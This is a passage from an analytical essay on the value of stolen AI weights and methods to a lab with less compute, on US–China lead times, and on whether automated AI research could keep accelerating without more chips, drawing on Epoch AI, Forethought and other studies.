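### Anthropic's case for a 12 to 24 month lead

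Anthropic's *2028*, a policy paper published in May 2026, bases a political argument on the same mechanism. The company, which competes with Chinese labs, estimates that American models are "at least several months ahead" of Chinese ones. It argues that the United States could lock in a lead of 12 to 24 months by 2028 if it stopped chip smuggling, the use of American chips in foreign data centers, and large-scale distillation of American models.

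Anthropic's reasoning is close to the Jones equation. The company argues that an advantage in compute "compounds into algorithmic advantage" through experiments, and it expects this effect to strengthen as AI does more of the research.

The growth rates in the example give some support to the lower end of Anthropic's range. If the lead was six months in May 2026 and grew by four months a year, it would reach 14 months two years later. If the leader's compute grew only 2.6-fold a year, the lead would reach about 10 months. A 24-month lead would require much tighter limits on China, whose compute could grow only about 1.35-fold a year while the leader's grew 3.3-fold.

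But Anthropic's plan would also stop distillation, which works like a series of small thefts and keeps Chinese models closer to the frontier than their compute alone would. Ending it could make the lead over those models longer than compute growth implies.

A theft of weights would erase even a two-year lead at once, but only until the leader finished its next model.

### When a temporary gain is enough

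A temporary gain can still decide the outcome if something irreversible happens before it fades. Anthropic's example is its own model Claude Mythos Preview, which can find software vulnerabilities and combine them into attacks. In April 2026, the developers of the Firefox browser used it to fix more security bugs than they had fixed in all of 2025. An attacker with the same model could have exploited those bugs until users received the fixes. A few months of access would be enough, regardless of the attacker's position four years later. Anthropic expects that a state could deploy such a capability "in weeks, not years."

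AI that can automate research would be another such threshold. Chan and colleagues calculate that full automation would make AI progress ten times as fast within about a year and a half, if the returns to research are as high as the estimates they cite and no other bottleneck appears. They warn that a state could use this acceleration to turn a modest military lead into a decisive one. They also point out that the spread of AI capabilities could help preserve checks on power. By that logic, a theft could prevent the leader from gaining a decisive advantage, as well as help the thief gain one.

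A thief that copies the leader's model reaches a threshold after the leader does. To act first, it must put the model to use faster than the leader. Anthropic worries that, even without theft, China could put slightly weaker models to use faster across its economy and armed forces.

A pause by the leader would also help the thief. In six months, the thief in the example makes as much progress as the leader normally makes in four, so a six-month pause would close a four-month gap. The leader would pull ahead again afterward, so the pause matters most if a threshold can be reached during those months.

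The thief could also overtake the leader if its head start were longer than the leader's lead. Stolen methods alone can at best give it the leader's efficiency, so it would still be behind if it had less compute. But it may also have methods of its own that the leader lacks. A thief with half the leader's compute would need to be twice as efficient to catch up. If its own discoveries made it three times as efficient, it would have 1.5 times the leader's effective compute. It would lose that advantage in about six months if the gap moved 2.25-fold a year in the leader's favor.

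*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) describes a fictional theft in which most of these conditions hold. In mid-2026, the Chinese collective DeepCent is about six months behind the American company OpenBrain. OpenBrain then builds Agent-2, a model that triples the speed of its algorithmic progress, and keeps it for internal use. Chinese spies steal the weights in February 2027. China's compute has doubled in a year, and DeepCent has half as much as OpenBrain.

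In the model, the stolen weights multiply DeepCent's research effort by a large factor. Kokotajlo and colleagues attribute about half of past AI progress to algorithms and half to compute, so tripling the speed of algorithmic progress roughly doubles the overall pace. If DeepCent would otherwise have built a similar model six months later, it gains at most about six months of extra progress from the theft. DeepCent also gains some usable compute. Its chips are of mixed quality and hard to connect, but within about a month Agent-2 helps its engineers run them almost as efficiently as the Americans run theirs. This gain is also one-time, because little inefficiency is left to remove.

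The stolen copy of Agent-2 starts going out of date immediately, because OpenBrain updates the model every day. By March, OpenBrain has built Agent-3, which makes algorithmic progress four times as fast as it would be without AI. DeepCent has narrowed the gap but has less compute and an older model. The scenario is fiction and is not evidence that a real theft would go this way, but it illustrates how short-lived the gain from a single theft might be when the leader is moving quickly.

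The Chinese leadership in the scenario also has to decide when to steal. Stealing an earlier model, Agent-1, would have raised China's research speed by nearly 50 percent. But the leadership expects OpenBrain to notice the theft and tighten security, so it may get only one chance, which may disappear if it waits too long.

Under the fading formula, a thief might gain more by waiting. In the example with compute tripling, a thief that reaches a threshold one year after stealing methods gets there nine months early, while one that reaches it four years after the theft gets there only two months early. A thief with one chance gains most by stealing shortly before it would reach a threshold, as long as it leaves enough time to put the software to use.

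## What is stolen software worth to an actor with less compute?

A thief with fewer chips than the victim gains less from stolen software, even at first. It can run fewer copies of a stolen model and has less compute to train a successor, and some stolen methods help less in its smaller training runs. The examples so far left this out and gave every thief the same initial gain.

### How many copies can the thief run?

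A stolen model needs about as much compute per copy for the thief as for the victim, so a thief with a tenth of the victim's inference compute can run about a tenth as many automated researchers at once. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) applies this reasoning to whole economies. It argues that the United States, with roughly ten times China's compute, could employ about ten times as many AI workers.

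Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?* puts the number at 7 million, with a 90 percent interval from 400,000 to about 300 million. In late 2025, OpenAI had the equivalent of about 480,000 H100 chips for running models, enough for some 10^25 computing operations a day. GPT-5 needs 100 to 600 billion operations for each token, the word fragment in which models read and write. Combined with data on ChatGPT use, this suggests about 19 trillion tokens a day. On software tasks that take a person an hour, GPT-5 uses 100,000 to a million tokens, so an eight-hour day of human work takes 0.8 to 8 million tokens. Dividing the daily total by this range gives 2.4 to 24 million digital workers. Epoch AI combined this result with a second method, based on the speed of human thought, to reach its final estimate. These workers can do only the tasks that AI can already do.

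Much of that uncertainty is about how many tokens equal a day's work, and it affects the thief and the victim in the same way. A thief with a tenth of the victim's chips would have a tenth of the victim's workers, whether that meant 40,000 or 30 million.

Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot released in July 2026, is a larger and more recent example, with 2.8 trillion weights. Morph's *InferenceX, explained* lists a test in which each Nvidia B300 chip processed 6,083 tokens a second while each user received 50. If the agents wrote all those tokens, one chip served about 120 agents. But the figure may include text that the agents only read, and coding agents read far more than they write. In the sessions that the testing company Artificial Analysis recorded for *First results from AA-AgentPerf* (2026), an average request contains about 27,000 tokens of input, and the output is often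 only a few hundred. If the figure includes input, one chip would serve only one or two agents at that ratio.

If the true figure is ten agents per chip, a lab with 100,000 B300s for its own research could run a million agents, and a thief with 10,000 B300s could run 100,000.

### Chips with less memory

The thief's share may be even smaller if its chips have less memory. A group of chips has to hold the model's weights and a cache of intermediate results for each agent it serves. The cache saves the model from reprocessing the agent's earlier text at each step. The weights take up the same space however many agents use them, so having less memory reduces only the space for caches.

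Kimi K3's weights take up 1.4 terabytes at half a byte each. Huawei's Ascend 950DT chip has 144 gigabytes of memory, according to the Chinese technology site 快科技's *Kimi K3也为国产AI芯片优化* (2026), and a B300 has 288. After loading the weights, sixteen B300s have 3.2 terabytes left for agents, while sixteen Ascends have 0.9 terabytes, only 28 percent as much. Spreading one set of weights over more chips reduces this disadvantage, and in a very large group the Ascends would have close to half as much memory left as the same number of B300s.

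SemiAnalysis' *DeepSeek V4 Pro on AgentX* describes a similar effect in a comparison of two Nvidia chips serving 384 agents at once. The B300 has 50 percent more memory than the B200, and the article reports that its cache held 43 million tokens, compared with 22 million on the B200. The larger cache raised output, but not by enough to make the B300 clearly better value for money.

Older chips can be a greater handicap, especially where power is scarce. Nvidia reports that its GB300 system runs up to 20 times as many agents per megawatt as the older H200 when running DeepSeek V4 Pro at the fastest speed tested. This probably overstates the newer system's advantage, because Nvidia tuned the GB300 itself, while Artificial Analysis set up the H200 and warns that it may have more room for improvement. A thief could also run more agents on the same chips by letting each agent work more slowly.

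Better software can make up for some missing memory. Downing (2026), in *MiniMax says its M4 model on Huawei’s Ascend 950DT matches rivals*, reports that M4 generates 1,589 tokens per second per chip, which MiniMax says matches rival models on the GB300. M4 achieves this by moving its cache to solid-state drives. A thief could try the same method, but the stolen model would have been designed for the victim's chips, and the thief could not redesign it without retraining it. 快科技 relays an online commenter's estimate, based on published specifications and not on tests of either chip, that the Ascend 950DT produces more tokens per watt than the B300 when running Kimi K3.

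### What fewer copies mean for research

A thief that runs fewer copies also gets a smaller boost to its research. Suppose the owner in Banerjee's example of a fivefold boost gets one unit of research effort from its human staff and four from its AI researchers. A thief with equally good staff and a tenth of the chips gets only 0.4 units from the same model, so its research effort rises 1.4-fold. If compute triples every year, as in the earlier calculation, a 1.4-fold boost puts the thief about two months ahead of its old schedule in the long run, compared with about nine months for a fivefold boost.

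The thief can offset some of its compute disadvantage by using a larger share of its chips to run AI researchers. If the leader needs nine tenths of its inference chips for customers, a thief with a tenth as many inference chips and no customers can run as many AI researchers as the leader.

The shortage of copies would also matter less if AI could do every part of a researcher's job. By Epoch AI's central estimate, a thief with a tenth of OpenAI's inference chips would have 700,000 digital workers, while all the frontier labs together had around 10,000 employees. The thief would probably run short of chips for experiments before researchers.

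### Training a successor

A stolen model starts to go out of date once the victim builds a better one, and the thief has to train any successor on its own chips. Suppose the victim trained the stolen model with 100 units of compute and the thief has 10. Even with all of the victim's methods, the thief's new model would have a tenth of the stolen model's effective compute. Under the power law that Whitfill and colleagues estimated, it could handle tasks only about a third as long as those the stolen model can handle.

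The thief would therefore do better to keep using the stolen model until its own training caught up. If its compute grows 2.2-fold a year, as in the earlier example, and its methods improve at the same rate, its effective compute grows 4.8-fold a year. At that rate, it needs about a year and a half to match the model it stole.

The actor could also continue training the stolen weights instead of starting from scratch. On the simplest accounting, this adds its 10 units of compute to the victim's 100, which raises effective compute by 10 percent and task length by about 4 percent. Training aimed at a particular skill could achieve more, and so could distillation, which reduces the compute a new model needs.

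A thief with little compute may still have enough for one large training run. RAND compares AI chips to factory equipment. A company with fewer production lines can still make a flagship product, but it makes fewer products and fewer units. Final training runs took only about a tenth of OpenAI's research compute, so a rival with a tenth as much compute could match those runs if it used all of it for training.

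Putting all its compute into training would normally be a bad plan for a rival, because it would have none left to find out which training methods work. Stealing proven methods removes much of that problem. The rival can then move compute from experiments to training and perhaps reproduce the victim's current model. But in the meantime it does little research toward the next model, so it may need to steal again.

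Weaker chips also make a large run harder. RAND estimated in 2025 that matching a cluster of 100,000 Nvidia B200s might take 300,000 of Huawei's Ascend 910C chips. The Huawei cluster would use more energy, and dividing the work among its chips would be harder.

### Which methods work best in large runs?

So far, we have assumed that stolen methods improve small training runs by the same factor as large ones. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues tested that assumption on methods from the past decade in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025). They were trying to explain an earlier estimate that language-model training had become 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023.

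The researchers first trained a small Transformer with 3.6 million weights, replaced one modern component at a time with an older version, and measured how much more compute the model needed to predict text equally well. Most components made little difference. A newer activation function, the formula each artificial neuron applies to its input, cut the compute needed by a factor of 1.17. A newer way of representing each word's position in a sentence cut it by a factor of 1.44. Even the largest reductions were below a factor of four.

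The components also helped less together than their separate results suggested. The separate gains from four of them multiply to 3.43, but when Gundlach and colleagues changed all four at once, the gain was only 1.33. They suggest that an old component may do worse in a modern model than in the older design it was made for.

The researchers then compared Transformers with LSTMs, the older design behind the 6.3-fold and 26-fold advantages mentioned earlier. They trained models of several sizes and fitted a curve to the results for each design. Prediction error above an unavoidable minimum fell in proportion to C^(−0.093) for the Transformer and C^(−0.067) for the LSTM, where C is training compute. To match a Transformer trained with compute C, an LSTM therefore needs compute proportional to C^(0.093/0.067), or C^1.39. The Transformer's advantage is the ratio of the two amounts, so it grows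 as C^0.39. Each tenfold increase in compute multiplies the advantage by about 2.4.

Gundlach and colleagues found, by calculation, one other change whose benefit depends strongly on scale. A 2020 rule for dividing compute between a larger model and more training text gave too little to text as runs grew. A 2022 rule, known as Chinchilla scaling, corrected this. The correction makes little difference in runs of moderate size but reduces the compute needed by a factor of nearly 10 at the 2025 frontier, which they take to be 2 × 10^23 operations.

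Extending these results to that frontier gives a total gain of 21,400-fold over the LSTM. Switching to the Transformer contributes a factor of 846, and the new rule contributes a factor of nearly 10. Together, these two changes account for 91 percent of the total on a logarithmic scale. The other methods combined contribute a factor of about 2.5.

For 2012 to 2023, the paper accounts for a 6,930-fold gain, or about 2.2-fold a year. Cunningham and colleagues summarize the findings as progress of about 1.5-fold a year at small scale and 2.5-fold at the frontier, which would compound over ten years to 58-fold and about 9,500-fold. Gundlach and colleagues conclude that algorithmic progress has benefited developers of large models more than developers of smaller ones.

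### Compared with which model?

Measured progress also depends on the older method used for comparison. Gundlach and colleagues imagine a series of Transformers, each trained with more compute than the last but with the same methods. All of them use a mixture of experts, a design that activates only part of the model for each token. Their efficiency appears to rise by 63 percent a year when compared with LSTMs, because LSTMs fall further behind as runs get larger. Their advantage over ordinary Transformers stays at a factor of two.

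Stolen software is valuable to a thief if it improves on the methods the thief already uses. Transformers and Chinchilla scaling are already public, so stealing them would gain nothing. The value of a theft depends on the methods the victim has kept secret, and outsiders cannot measure how the benefits of those methods depend on scale.

The historical figures are also uncertain. The largest Transformers in the experiments had 29 million weights, and the researchers extended their curves to training runs about a million times larger. In an appendix, their central estimate of the total gain by 2023 is 3,360. When they changed the difference between the two slopes by 25 percent in either direction, the total ranged from 485 to 35,860. The two scale-dependent changes still accounted for most of it.

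The experiments also leave out better training data and the reinforcement learning behind reasoning models, which rewards a model for reaching correct answers. *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*, from the research organization Forethought, covers some of these missing methods. It cites two studies in which the benefit of a mixture of experts grows with compute, reaching a factor of 7 or 20, compared with the factor of two that Gundlach and colleagues assumed. Reinforcement learning may also depend on scale, because a weak model rarely succeeds and so gets few rewards to learn from, but Forethought found no conclusive measurement of this. It also cites a study in which filtering the training data helped small runs and hurt large ones, so a few methods may help a thief with less compute more than they help the victim.

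### How much could a small thief lose?

In the extreme case from Cunningham and colleagues described earlier, capability is T times the smaller of A and T, or min(A, T) · T.

Suppose a thief has T = 10 and A = 8, so its capability is 8 × 10 = 80. It then steals methods with A = 100. T is now the smaller number, so capability rises only to 10 × 10 = 100. Under the usual formula, A · T, it would rise to 1,000.

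The results for the Transformer suggest something in between. Suppose the victim's runs use T = 100, ten times the thief's. In a run of that size, the stolen methods are 12.5 times as good as the thief's own (100 ÷ 8). If this advantage shrinks with scale as the Transformer's does, it falls by a factor of 2.4 in the thief's runs, to about 5.1.

| How the stolen methods depend on scale | Capability before theft | Capability after theft |
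|---|---|---|
| Not at all (A · T) | 80 | 1,000 |
| As the Transformer does | 80 | about 410 |
| Extreme case (min(A, T) · T) | 80 | 100 |

Even in the extreme case, the theft would be worth more if it let the thief move compute from experiments to training. Doubling training compute (T) from 10 to 20 would raise capability to 400 with the stolen methods, but only to 160 with the thief's own methods.

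The part of A that the thief cannot use yet may become useful later. If the thief's compute grows 2.2-fold a year, its training runs will reach the victim's present size in about three years. But by then the thief might have found similar methods itself. Forethought argues that scale-dependent methods become easier to discover as compute grows, because they beat well-tuned older methods by a wider margin. If the thief's A would have grown as fast as its T without the theft, then in the extreme case stealing the software would keep it only 25 percent ahead of where it would otherwise have been throughout those three years.

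Stolen weights don't have this problem, because the victim has already done the large training run. The finished model contains the full benefit of the victim's methods at that scale, so a thief with little training compute may gain much more from the weights than from the recipe that produced them, if it has enough chips to run the model.

### Does scale dependence matter less than it seems?

One reply, which Cunningham and colleagues suggest, is that labs short of chips might look for methods that suit smaller runs. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* offers some support. It describes how the Chinese lab DeepSeek, with limited hardware, found methods that gave frontier performance without frontier compute.

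This makes it more plausible that an actor could keep improving without more chips, but it does not make the leader's methods more useful to a thief. If labs develop methods for the size of run they expect to do, a leader with plenty of compute will have methods suited to large runs. A thief with little compute would have to develop its own methods or steal from a lab whose compute is closer to its own.

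In *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, Davidson (2026) of Forethought accepts that larger runs inflate estimates of algorithmic progress, but argues that the error is small when companies compare recent models with each other.

In an example with invented numbers, a company trains one model with 10^25 operations in 2025 and a better one with 3 × 10^25 in 2026. Matching the new model with the old methods would have taken 10^26, so the new methods appear 3.3 times as efficient. To remove the effect of the larger run, the company tries the new methods with only 10^25 operations. The old methods would need 2.5 × 10^25 to match that result, so the corrected gain is a factor of 2.5, which is still substantial. Davidson guesses that companies measure progress every few months, in which case compute grows less between measurements and the correction would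 be smaller. He asks companies to publish the data that would settle the question.

The correction is small because the two training runs are close in size. The difference in size between a thief's runs and the victim's may be much larger. In the example, reducing compute threefold lowers the gain from a factor of 3.3 to 2.5. If the gain kept shrinking at that rate, the same methods would give a factor of about 1.8 to a thief with a tenth of the compute the company used in 2026, and no gain to a thief with a hundredth.

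## Could automated researchers keep progress going without more compute?

An actor that cannot get more chips could try to use its existing chips better. A large team of AI researchers might design experiments more carefully, end unpromising ones early and learn more from small runs. If their discoveries produced more and better AI researchers, progress could keep accelerating on a fixed stock of chips. Compute growth would then no longer set the long-run pace, and the first premise of the level-effect argument would be false. Whether this happens depends largely on how easily research labor can replace experimental compute.

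### A ceiling on research effort

Economists describe how two inputs combine with a production function. The usual one in this debate has a constant elasticity of substitution (CES):

R = [γ·E^ρ + (1 − γ)·L^ρ]^(1/ρ)

Here R is research effort, E is experimental compute, and L is research labor, both human and AI. The weight γ, between 0 and 1, measures the importance of compute. The parameter ρ determines how easily one input can replace the other, and the elasticity of substitution is σ = 1/(1 − ρ). At σ = 0, the inputs are useful only in fixed proportions, like left and right shoes. Above 1, research is possible with either input alone.

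Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D* uses an elasticity of 0.7 as an example, which the economists Oberfield and Raval estimated for labor and capital in American manufacturing. It corresponds to ρ of about −0.4. With equal weights, and with today's compute and labor both set to 1, the formula becomes

R = (0.5 + 0.5·L^(−0.4))^(−2.5)

As L grows, the second term shrinks toward zero and R approaches 0.5^(−2.5), or about 5.7, so even an unlimited number of researchers could raise research effort only about 5.7-fold. The table shows how research effort grows at this and other elasticities when compute stays fixed.

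| Research labor | σ = 0.71 | σ = 0.83 | σ = 1 | σ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ×10 | ×2.4 | ×2.8 | ×3.2 | ×4.3 |
| ×100 | ×3.9 | ×6.0 | ×10 | ×30 |
| ×1,000 | ×4.9 | ×10 | ×32 | ×266 |
| Unlimited | ×5.7 | ×32 | no ceiling | no ceiling |

Near the ceiling, only more compute helps much. Doubling experimental compute would double the ceiling to 11.3. The ceiling also depends on the weight given to compute. It would be 2.8 with a weight of two thirds and 15.6 with a weight of one third.

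Like the thief with the fivefold boost in Banerjee's example, a lab at the ceiling would see its progress surge, then return to the pace that compute growth sets. Suppose a thief's compute triples every year, its human staff would otherwise have grown in step, and λ/β is 1. Then even an unlimited supply of stolen AI researchers would, in the long run, make its methods at most 5.7 times as efficient as they would otherwise have been. Its methods would be about 19 months ahead of their old schedule, but its effective compute, which grows ninefold a year, would be only nine or ten months ahead.

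### When would progress keep accelerating?

Forethought's *Will AI R&D automation cause a software intelligence explosion?* argues that AI software has probably been improving faster than the research effort behind it has grown. If AI did the research, better software would therefore add research effort faster than ideas got harder to find. The paper examines two main obstacles. A fixed stock of chips limits how many experiments can run at once, and training each new generation of models could take months.

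Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, derive the conditions for an explosion when AI can fully replace human researchers and the stock of chips is fixed. Better methods let the same chips run more AI researchers, so research labor grows in proportion to algorithmic efficiency, A. What happens next depends on the elasticity:

- If σ is above 1, progress explodes if λ/β is above 1.
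- If σ equals 1, it explodes if (1 − γ)·λ/β is above 1.
- If σ is below 1, it explodes only if β is negative, so that improvements get easier to find as methods improve.

In the last case, research effort reaches a limit, so adding AI researchers cannot sustain an acceleration. Whitfill and Wu consider a negative β implausible because it would mean that even a fixed team of human researchers would produce an explosion.

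The earlier formula for AI researchers who improve with better methods used a fixed share, α, for their contribution to research effort, which corresponds to σ equal to 1. With σ at 0.71 and equal weights, the share falls from 0.5 to 0.28 when labor grows tenfold, and to 0.14 when it grows a hundredfold. With σ above 1, the share rises toward 1 as labor grows. A feedback that is strong today can therefore weaken or strengthen as the number of AI researchers grows.

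Chan and colleagues cite estimates of 1.2 to 1.9 for λ/β, which would be high enough for an explosion if σ were above 1. If σ were exactly 1 and the weights were equal, λ/β would have to exceed 2, so none of the estimates would be high enough.

Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* estimates the returns to research at 0.4 to 3.6, with a median of 1.2, after adjusting for compute bottlenecks and for AI becoming smarter. In its estimates, full automation would make software progress 2 to 32 times as fast as in 2020–2024, with a median of 8, and there is about a 60 percent chance that progress would then accelerate further, at least initially. If research effort could speed up progress by a factor of at most 5.7, the lab would need more compute to reach even the median speed-up.

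### What four labs bought

Whitfill and Wu also tried to measure the elasticity from how AI labs' purchases changed with prices. If chips can easily replace workers, a lab should buy many more chips per worker when computing gets cheaper relative to wages, but if it needs the two in fixed proportions, the ratio should stay the same. In the CES function, a 1 percent rise in wages relative to the price of compute raises compute per worker by σ percent.

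The data cover OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and the Chinese lab DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, with only 27 observations, each for one company in one year. Over this period, computing became much cheaper relative to wages, and the labs spent a growing share of their budgets on it. The first version of the analysis gives an elasticity of 2.58. At that value, if the price of compute relative to wages halved, a lab would use six times as much compute per worker.

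The second version counts how many experiments a lab can run at close to the size of its largest training runs. Training runs grew so fast that each such experiment became more expensive relative to wages, even though computing got cheaper. The labs still shifted their spending toward experiments, as they would if researchers could not do without them. The estimated elasticity is −0.10, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero, although the model does not allow negative values.

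The two estimates disagree because they make different assumptions about experiments. Chance is not a good explanation, since even when Whitfill and Wu allow for errors in their data, each estimate is more than two standard errors away from 1, on opposite sides. The first version has better data behind it. But if it were correct, adding the size of training runs to the analysis should not have changed its estimate, but it fell from 2.58 to about zero.

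The data on research compute are the weakest part. According to a press report, OpenAI spent a third as much on research compute as on training compute in 2024, and Whitfill and Wu applied this ratio to every lab in every year. An error that was the same every year would not affect the result, but the real ratio probably changed. In 2025, for example, OpenAI spent more on research compute while using less compute for its final training run.

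A fixed ratio also means that the number of frontier-size experiments never changes in the data, even though the second version is supposed to measure how labs respond to the cost of those experiments. In effect, it only tests whether staff numbers varied with relative prices after accounting for training compute. Whitfill and Wu warn that its estimate could be "badly wrong."

The other figures involve guesswork too. Staff numbers include people who do no research, many wage figures come from job postings and salary websites, and the researchers had to guess which chips each lab was using. They also treated all workers as equally skilled. They got similar results when they varied some of these choices, but do not claim to have settled which version is right.

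### Is AI research like manufacturing?

Epoch AI would consider a software intelligence explosion about as likely as not if research labor were the only input, but it expects a shortage of experiments to prevent one. Among the software fields it examined, AI has had both the fastest growth in experimental compute and the fastest improvement in software, each about three- to fourfold a year. Epoch AI takes this as a sign that experiments matter, although the similar growth rates don't show how well labor could replace experiments.

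If the elasticity is like the one in manufacturing, Epoch AI expects an explosion to end before efficiency improves tenfold. It adds that scientists have already automated much of their work with software libraries, coding tools and laboratory equipment, and that no dramatic acceleration followed. But it calls the evidence low-quality and does not rule out an elasticity of 1 or more in AI research.

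Davidson replied in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), which he calls a rough research note. He reports that elasticities estimated in other parts of the economy imply ceilings between about 2 and 100. A ceiling of 6 would mean that trillions of AI researchers far more capable than any person could improve algorithms only six times as fast as people do now. Davidson finds any ceiling below 10 implausible, given how much compute such researchers could save by running smaller experiments, stopping them early and optimizing every layer of the software. A washing-machine factory has no equivalent way of saving on equipment. His judgment concerns a situation nobody has observed, though he based it partly on conversations with AI researchers.

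Davidson's objection to the data is stronger. Studies of other industries often cover only about a twofold change in the ratio of labor to capital, while an intelligence explosion would multiply research labor by many powers of ten. The studies also measure the effect of hiring more workers, not of making workers smarter or faster. In a survey he cites, eight AI researchers guessed how much faster progress would be if everyone at a lab were as good as its best employee instead of its median one. Their median answer was six times.

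The elasticity may also rise over time. A factory that suddenly gets more workers has too few machines for them at first, but over the years it can find ways of working that need fewer machines per worker. Davidson argues that fast AI researchers could reorganize their work in days or weeks.

He thinks ρ is most likely between −0.2 and 0, which means an elasticity between 0.83 and 1. In that range, he expects bottlenecks to make little difference until AI has increased research labor more than 1,000-fold. But the table above shows a substantial difference at 1,000-fold, where research effort rises 10-fold at an elasticity of 0.83 and 32-fold at 1. Overall, he estimates a 10 to 40 percent chance that effective compute for training could grow at least 100,000-fold in less than a year without new hardware.

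### Fewer large experiments and no slowdown

Davidson also questions whether a fixed stock of chips means a fixed number of experiments. If methods become twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many experiments with models of a given capability. Both inputs to research, labor and experiments, then grow with A. In the CES function, multiplying both inputs by A multiplies research effort by A, so the condition for an explosion becomes λ/β > 1 even if labor is a poor substitute for experiments.

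A skeptic can reply that labs need experiments close to the size of their largest training runs. When methods improve, a lab uses them to train a better model on the same number of chips. An experiment one hundredth the size of that run still needs one hundredth of its compute, so the lab can run no more such experiments than before. The second version of Whitfill and Wu's analysis rests on this assumption.

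Forethought answers that if experiments near the frontier were a tight bottleneck, algorithmic progress should have slowed over the past decade, and Davidson sees no sign that it did. Training runs grew much faster than the world's supply of AI compute, so the world could run fewer and fewer of these experiments. With training compute growing fivefold a year and the world's AI compute growing 3.3-fold, the number of such experiments falls by about a third every year.

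This is good evidence against a tight bottleneck for the world as a whole, but weaker evidence against one for a single lab, because the leading labs took a growing share of the world's chips. OpenAI's total compute grew about fourfold a year in 2024 and 2025, so its capacity for large experiments shrank much less than the world's.

Automated researchers may also change which input limits progress. When labor and experiments are poor substitutes, progress depends on whichever is scarcer. If labs were short of good researchers over the past decade, running fewer large experiments would have slowed them only slightly. Millions of AI researchers would end that shortage, and experiments could then become the bottleneck for the first time.

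Davidson adds that labs might be able to learn what they need from ever smaller runs. According to Chan and colleagues, the limited data available rule out a software intelligence explosion if experiments have to grow in proportion to frontier training runs, but it is unclear whether they do. Researchers can already predict some results from very small runs, but they may learn little from small runs about what works at the frontier, especially when a method's benefit depends on scale.

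Other obstacles would remain even if experiments needed little compute. Chan and colleagues note that training runs can take three months or more, which limits how quickly one generation of AI researchers can produce the next. Labs could avoid some of the delay by repeatedly improving the same model after its main training run. The supply of internet text is also growing too slowly to support the current pace of progress beyond 2028. Models can generate and automatically check their own training data in mathematics and coding, but in fields such as biology they may have to wait for slower and more expensive real-world feedback.

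### How strong is the feedback now?

Cunningham and colleagues avoid some of the uncertainty about the elasticity by asking how strong the feedback between methods and AI researchers is today. Their threshold of 15 percent more research productivity per index point comes from the condition that the product of three quantities must exceed 1:

(λ/β) × (increase in research effort per index point) × (index points per unit of ln A) > 1

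The index is the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests of AI models into one score. They set λ/β at 1. From the relationship between models' scores and their training compute, they estimate that making methods 2.7 times as efficient (an increase of 1 in ln A) adds 6.5 points. Research effort must therefore rise by at least 1/6.5, or about 15 percent, for each point. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Claude Opus 4.7, so switching to it would have had to make Anthropic's researchers 15 percent more productive.

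Their estimate of about 9 percent comes from a longer comparison. Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, when it was unclear whether AI made engineers more productive at all. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher, and in 2026 Anthropic's engineers reported that AI made them about four times as productive. Spreading a fourfold gain over 16 points gives ln 4 ÷ 16, or about 9 percent per point.

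The 9 percent figure is probably too high as an average. Workers tend to overestimate how much AI helps them, and labor is only one input to research. Some of the gain may have come from running more AI rather than from using better AI. Technical workers surveyed by METR reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times, which would work out to only 2 to 4 percent per point. But an average over 16 points would not show whether the gain per point has risen recently, and Cunningham and colleagues expect later models to add more than earlier ones did.

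The 15 percent threshold is also uncertain. It assumes that algorithmic efficiency and research effort both triple every year. Epoch AI's best guess is that efficiency grows tenfold a year. In that case, λ/β would be about 2.1, the threshold would fall to about 7 percent, and the reported fourfold gain would be enough to cross it. The result that AI has not yet reached self-sustaining acceleration therefore depends on which estimate of algorithmic progress is right.

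Crossing the threshold might also produce only a short burst of progress. Cunningham and colleagues describe a case in which training requires two processes, the total compute is the sum of what each uses, and AI can improve only one of them. If each uses half of the compute, even reducing the first one's share to zero would only double overall efficiency. Progress would then stall until AI could improve the second process too.

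### An explosion in 49 percent of simulations

*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) separates two kinds of improvement that the other models combine. Capability is the share of research tasks that AI can do at all. Efficiency is how much research a given amount of inference compute produces on those tasks. A sustained intelligence explosion requires both to improve fast enough.

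If only efficiency improves, the tasks that still need people limit total research effort. With Tadepalli's central value of 0.61 for the elasticity of substitution between research tasks, unlimited AI labor could raise research effort at most 5.9-fold when AI can do half the tasks, and about 370-fold when it can do 90 percent. If only capability improves, the lab has to spread the same AI labor over more and more tasks.

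Tadepalli estimates that efficiency grew 2.5-fold a year, based on four sources, including the falling cost of reaching a fixed score on a science test. Research staff grew about 2.4-fold a year. On a logarithmic scale, efficiency grew 1.07 times as fast as research staff, just above the required ratio of 1.

Capability passes more easily. The length of tasks that AI can complete has doubled every 131 days since 2023, and Tadepalli attributes 46 percent of this growth to software. Tadepalli also estimates that each doubling lets AI take over about 60 percent of the work that only people could do before, based on how long people took to complete 96 of METR's test tasks. These estimates give a capability ratio of 3.45.

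Tadepalli then ran 200,000 simulations with different values for the uncertain inputs. Efficiency was high enough in 56 percent of them, capability in 85 percent, and both were in 49 percent. Knowing the true growth rate of efficiency would remove 45 percent of the uncertainty about whether an explosion occurs, more than knowing all the other inputs together would.

Tadepalli does not treat the 49 percent as the probability of an explosion. The model includes the compute that runs AI researchers but not the compute used for experiments and training. It can therefore show whether AI labor could replace human labor, but not whether research could continue without more chips.

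Two changes to the figures suggest how much compute could matter. The first is to count experimental compute as part of research input, which Tadepalli measures by staff alone. If total research effort grew threefold a year, as Cunningham and colleagues assume when they include this compute, the efficiency ratio would fall from 1.07 to about 0.84.

The second concerns the size of training runs. One of the four sources for efficiency growth separates out the improvements that work equally well at every size, and these raise efficiency by only about 9 percent a year. If these were the only improvements possible on a fixed stock of chips, the ratio would be about 0.1. But that source measures training rather than the cost of running AI researchers. The cost of reaching a fixed score on the science test is closer to what should go into the model, and it gives a ratio of 1.36.

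The model may also understate the chance of an explosion, because it would treat AI that chose research directions better than any person as only a gain in efficiency. Tadepalli notes that other forecasts give such superhuman judgment a large role.

### What a thief could do past the threshold

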